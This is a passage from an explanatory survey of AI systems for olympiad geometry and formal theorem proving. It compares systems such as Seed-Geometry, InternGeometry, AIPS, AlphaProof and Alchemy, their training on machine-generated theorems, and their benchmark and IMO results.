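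Seed-Geometry's engine is a C++ rewrite that runs about 100 times faster than TongGeometry's. ByteDance also dropped the second model, which estimates how many steps remain, after finding that its errors could make a large search worse. This need not contradict TongGeometry's result, where such a model helped solve two more problems. TongGeometry ran on one graphics card, so it benefited from being selective about which branches to test, while Seed-Geometry can test nearly all of them. Seed-Geometry solved the 2025 IMO geometry problem in two seconds after people had translated the statement.

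InternGeometry changes AlphaGeometry's loop the most. A 32-billion-parameter language model reasons in ordinary language, then either adds a point or proposes an intermediate fact for the engine to prove. It gets the result back and tries again, up to 200 times, and its earlier steps are summarized to keep the record short. When Zhao and colleagues allowed it only to add points, performance fell sharply.

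Its training began with 7,000 examples made by translating existing problems and adding worked solutions. It then trained on another 6,000 synthetic problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success instead of giving it answers to copy. The model is rewarded for a step only if the whole proof succeeds and the step was useful, so it gets no reward for adding a point that the final proof never uses. The program adjusts the length of the required proofs during training to keep the problems from being too easy or too hard. Training only on hard problems worked badly because the model rarely completed any of them.

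Zhao and colleagues stress that InternGeometry's 13,000 training examples are 0.004% as many as AlphaGeometry2's. The comparison is a bit misleading, because InternGeometry started from a large model that had already learned to reason about mathematics, while some of AlphaGeometry2's models learned everything they knew from synthetic theorems. Still, InternGeometry shows that a capable general model needs little specialised data to learn to work with a geometry engine.

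Euclid-Omni has the lowest score in the table, but it aims to handle calculation problems as well as proofs. Most olympiad engines measure angles between whole lines, so they can't tell an angle from its supplement, such as 60° from 120°. This suits many contest proofs but works poorly for calculation problems. Li and colleagues base their engine on Euclid's *Elements*, and it solves 595 of 601 school-style calculation problems. By itself, the engine proves 16 of the thirty IMO problems. Prompting GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to suggest points raises that only to 17, while Euclid-Omni's own model, trained on 100,000 synthetic problems, raises it to 22. AlphaGeometry solved 21 when trained on 20 million examples, though most of those contained no auxiliary construction and all of Euclid-Omni's do.

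### Why the scores don't make a ranking

The two scores out of 30 cannot be compared directly with the two out of 50, because the larger set includes problems that the original language could not express. Even within a set, differences of one or two problems mean little. Seed-Geometry solves 43 problems, including three that AlphaGeometry2 misses, but it misses two of the 42 that AlphaGeometry2 solves. InternGeometry solves 44, including all of AlphaGeometry2's 42, but Zhao and colleagues took the other systems' scores from published reports and did not give all three systems the same computing time. The problem statements also differ, because each system has its own input language.

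Chervonyi and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested AlphaGeometry2 on 30 of the hardest problems that were shortlisted for the IMO but never used, and it solved 20. They chose only problems that AlphaGeometry2's language could express. ByteDance objected that this left out many hard problems and used a list of 39, of which its Seed-Geometry solved 22 and AlphaGeometry2 solved 19. But AlphaGeometry2 never attempted some of the problems counted as its failures, so its score depends on what its language covers as well as how well it proves theorems.

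Test conditions can change a system's score by more than any of these gaps. Duan and colleagues reported that the original AlphaGeometry solved 177 problems in HAGeo-409, using a search they cut down to save time. Zhu and colleagues report that the same system solved 112 with a wider search, on a version of the set with only five problems removed. Those five problems can't account for a difference of 65, and neither group's results explain it.

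## Did training on machine-generated proofs spread beyond geometry?

Training on machine-written proofs did become common outside geometry, though mostly with problems that people had written. Trinh and colleagues had hoped for more. They presented their method as a general one for any branch of mathematics that is short of human proofs, and listed what another branch would need:

- a formal language for its objects and definitions
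- a program that draws random premises
- a symbolic engine that works out what follows from them
- a traceback procedure for that engine

"Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations", the paper that introduced AlphaGeometry, listed four things needed to apply its method to another field: a formal language for the field's objects, a way to sample random premises, a symbolic engine, and a procedure for tracing each conclusion back to the premises it depends on. The paper expected difficulties with all four. Formal languages for combinatorics were still rudimentary, which made premises hard to write down and harder to sample. Building a strong engine takes deep expertise in any field. The paper left the attempt to future work.

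### Why geometry is an easy case

Generating proofs this way is practical only if the engine eventually stops, and in geometry it does. Bordg (2026), in *The Topological Dual of a Dataset*, points out that none of AlphaGeometry's deduction rules asserts that something exists. A rule can conclude that three points already in the diagram lie on a line, but it can't add a fourth point. The engine must eventually stop because a fixed set of points allows only a finite number of facts of the kinds it handles.

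Wei, Sun and Wang (2024) explain in *Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations* that deduction in algebra has no stopping point. If a ≤ b, then a + 1 ≤ b + 1, a + 2 ≤ b + 2, and so on, and hardly any of these results is worth learning from.

Many theorems in more advanced mathematics also claim that something exists. For example, for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n. The usual proof takes the smallest prime factor p of n! + 1. If p were no larger than n, it would divide n! and therefore also 1, which is impossible. The proof introduces n! + 1, which does not appear in the theorem, just as a geometry proof may introduce an auxiliary point. Trinh and colleagues give examples of such constructions from four other fields. But a generator for number theory would need an engine that could discover how n! + 1 helps prove the theorem, and DDAR's rules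 are all about points and lines. In their survey *AI for Mathematics*, Ju and Dong (2026) also judge that systems like AlphaGeometry may not transfer to other fields without substantial changes.

### Generated theorems before AlphaGeometry

The idea of training on generated theorems was several years old by 2024. In 2020, Yuhuai Wu, who later co-wrote the AlphaGeometry paper, created INT, a benchmark of equalities and inequalities, with Albert Jiang, Jimmy Ba and Roger Grosse. *Alchemy* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by a different Wu, describes how INT's generator starts from a simple expression and edits it repeatedly according to fixed axioms, so that the sequence of edits is the proof. INT tested whether provers could generalise, so its problems are much easier than olympiad ones. MetaGen, published by Wang and Deng, also in 2020, trained a neural network on human-written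 theorems to produce new ones in Metamath, a minimal proof language whose only operation is substitution.

Trinh and colleagues name a 2021 system by Firoiu and colleagues as the closest to their own, because it trained a prover only on theorems that a program had derived. That program could not introduce new objects into a proof. AlphaGeometry's advance was to use traceback to find auxiliary constructions in randomly generated material.

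### Inequalities, the closest transfer

Inequalities were a natural next field. In the *Nature* paper, Trinh and colleagues had compared a proof of a 1964 IMO inequality with a geometry proof, line by line, to show that both fit their framework. Five months later, Wei and colleagues released AIPS, an inequality prover, in a paper whose title, like AlphaGeometry's, ends with "without human demonstrations". They worked at the Beijing institute that also helped build TongGeometry.

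AIPS has its own symbolic engine, with six well-known inequality theorems and dozens of rules for rearranging expressions. One of the theorems is the AM-GM inequality, under which the average of non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean. To apply it to part of an expression, the engine works out whether the whole expression increases or decreases as that part grows. In xyz/(x + y + z), for instance, a larger denominator makes the fraction smaller. AM-GM gives x + y + z ≥ 3(xyz)^(1/3), so the fraction is at most (xyz)^(2/3)/3.

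The generator starts from thousands of random expressions that stay the same when a is replaced by b, b by c, and c by a. One is √(a² + 2bc) + √(b² + 2ca) + √(c² + 2ab). Jensen's inequality, another of the six theorems, shows that this is at most √3 · (a + b + c). The engine then applies more theorems and rearrangements to the result.

Since the consequences never end, Wei and colleagues limit each run to 25 rounds. After each round, the program keeps a limited number of inequalities, chosen by length. It also discards any whose two sides can never be equal, which removes loose bounds. The program keeps the example above because its two sides are equal when a = b = c. In eight hours on 32 processors, it produced 191,643 theorems.

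To prove that f ≤ g, AIPS finds an h with f ≤ h and then tries to prove h ≤ g. It can also work from the other side or rewrite the inequality. Each step offers many possible new goals, and a neural network scores them so the search continues from the most promising one. The network first learned to predict how deeply nested an inequality is, a rough measure of difficulty. AIPS then attempted about a thousand of its own generated problems, from simple to complex, and the network learned to distinguish goals that had led to a proof from those that had not.

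This network chooses among goals that the engine has already produced, whereas AlphaGeometry's language model proposes new objects. So AIPS carried over the generation of problems and proofs, but not the learned constructions.

Wei and colleagues tested their system on 20 inequalities from the IMO, its shortlists and national olympiads, allowing 90 minutes per problem on one processor core.

| Method | Solved, of 20 |
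|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 |
| LeanCopilot, an open prover for Lean | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 |
| Engine, trying goals in order | 4 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 Turbo choosing goals | 6 |
| Engine, preferring less nested goals | 7 |
| AIPS before practising on generated problems | 7 |
| AIPS | 10 |

With this training, the system solved three more problems, which is encouraging but weak evidence because the test was so small. The engine handles only inequalities in three or four variables, and people have to write its theorems and matching rules by hand, much as Trinh and colleagues had warned.

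More computation might not help as much as it did in geometry. Wei and colleagues found that long chains of reasoning can lead to trivial inequalities, while hard IMO inequalities typically need only two or three applications of a theorem. Still, the organisers of a major city's 2024 olympiad used one of the generated theorems as a contest problem.

### In Lean, the problems come from people

Lean can express mathematics from any field, so it can serve as the formal language. But it doesn't generate theorems by deducing everything that follows from random premises, so a prover needs another source of theorems to train on.

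Three systems show the main ways of getting formal statements for training. DeepSeek-Prover (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*) translated problems written by people into Lean. Alchemy altered theorems that were already in Lean.

| System | Where the statements come from | Where the proofs come from | What checks them |
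|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Random diagrams | The engine's deductions | The same engine |
| AIPS | Random symmetric expressions | The engine's deductions | The same engine |
| DeepSeek-Prover | 869,659 human problems, translated by a model | Attempts by a language model | Lean |
| AlphaProof | About 1 million human problems, translated by a model | Search guided by a neural network | Lean |
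| Alchemy | 110,657 theorems in Lean's library, altered by a program | The existing proof plus an added step | Lean |

DeepSeek-Prover's problems came from websites with school and undergraduate exercises, exams and competitions. Automatic translation introduced many errors. One translated problem assumed that z² = −1 for every complex number z, and anything follows from a false assumption. The program therefore tried to derive a contradiction from each set of assumptions, and discarded the problem if it succeeded. Even after filtering, at least a fifth of the statements were wrong, so Xin and colleagues had the model search for a proof and a disproof at the same time, stopping when it found either.

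Every proof or disproof that passed Lean's check went back into the training data, and the improved model then repeated the process. This produced 8 million statements with proofs. The trained model, with 64 attempts at each problem, solved 46.3% of the test half of miniF2F, a collection of 488 problems ranging from basic arithmetic to the IMO. GPT-4 solved 23.0%.

Such a loop is usually called expert iteration, and it predates AlphaGeometry. Trinh and colleagues contrasted their method with expert iteration, which finds new proofs only for problems that people have chosen. In their survey of earlier work, Xin and colleagues leave out AlphaGeometry, which had appeared four months earlier, and describe generators like INT and MetaGen as too dependent on predefined rules.

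AlphaProof used a similar approach on a far larger scale. Its translator turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. The translations didn't have to be faithful, since AlphaProof could still practise proving or disproving a mistranslated problem. Before it practised on these statements, its network also trained on a large body of code and mathematical writing, and on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs.

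Hubert and colleagues say that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, inspired AlphaProof's learning method. AlphaZero generated its own experience by playing itself from the opening position. Mathematics has no single opening position, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems.

Machine-generated statements helped with the hardest problems. When AlphaProof can't solve a problem, it can generate many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and train on them before trying again. On past IMO problems outside geometry, this raised its score from 43.7% to 58.3%, though it used vastly more computing per problem. AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 IMO this way, after two to three days of training for each.

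Lean's library was poorly equipped for olympiad geometry, so AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem in that contest. Together the systems scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of gold. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

Alchemy's method of generating theorems is the closest to AlphaGeometry's. Its program takes a theorem from Mathlib, Lean's main library, and looks for a second theorem that can be used to rewrite part of the first. Suppose the library contains the theorem that if a + b > c + d and m > 0, then m(a + b) > m(c + d). Because x > y exactly when eˣ > eʸ, the program can replace the conclusion with e^(m(a + b)) > e^(m(c + d)). To prove the new theorem, it adds a step that reverses the change and then reuses the old proof. The program expanded the set of theorems from 110,657 to more than 6.3 million.

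In Alchemy, Wu and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry as an earlier case of building statements and proofs from scratch, and compare their added proof step to an auxiliary point. The comparison is loose because their program has the step in advance, having just made the change that the step reverses, whereas AlphaGeometry had to find its auxiliary points by traceback. Training on the new theorems brought modest gains of 4.7 percentage points on a difficult set of library theorems and about 2.5 points, or roughly six problems, on miniF2F.

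### Olympiad geometry without a geometry engine

In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model reached olympiad gold with proofs written in ordinary language rather than a formal one (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*). Each earned full marks on five of the six problems. The problem they failed to solve was in combinatorics, so both must have solved the geometry problem without a geometry engine. Aristotle and Seed-Prover, which work in Lean, still used separate geometry solvers that year.

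Some Lean provers then began to manage without a geometry engine. AxiomProver, from the company Axiom, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, an American university contest, although it needed extra days for four of them. One problem involved circumcentres, the centres of circles drawn through three points, and Axiom (2026) had thought it might "require a full geometry engine, which AxiomProver doesn't have yet". The company concluded that such an engine is "Not A Must-Have" (a heading quoted on the Lean community's chat server by Zhao, 2026, in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*), but a single problem is weak evidence for that.

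*MechGeo* (2026) proves geometry theorems in Lean by turning them into equations between coordinates, an approach closer to Wu's method than to DDAR. Its language-model agent first breaks the problem into manageable pieces. For Problem 1 of the 2008 IMO, it replaced 16 quadratic equations in 22 unknowns with six systems, each with 10 unknowns, three equations and one extra condition, followed by two smaller systems. MechGeo proved all 43 past IMO problems in its test, after experts had corrected 14 of the translated statements. It also translated and proved Problem 2 of the 2026 IMO by itself.

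NVIDIA's Nemotron system solved the same geometry problem without a formal prover or any outside tool. Official graders gave it full marks on Problem 2 and 30 points overall in the 2026 contest, one above the gold threshold.

Two other systems had perfect scores that year. Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reported 42 points for dots-note-3.0, which its maker describes as a large language model. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Neither news report mentions a geometry engine or explains how the systems work, so it remains unclear whether they used one, especially for Celia.

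General-purpose models also did well in unofficial tests. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems in its ordinary coding agent. Other AI models graded the proofs, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the grading.

One of Nemotron's three models was trained on machine-generated proofs without a symbolic engine. Its 414,890 training examples were built from 15,818 human-written problems, and another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the initial proof attempts. More than half of the examples train the model to judge proofs, since Nemotron's own models had to decide which proofs were correct during the contest. The models' scores implied a total of about 32 points, two more than the official result, because they gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6. A separate panel of AI judges made the same mistake, so Moshkov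 and colleagues suspect that such models share a weakness in judging proofs.
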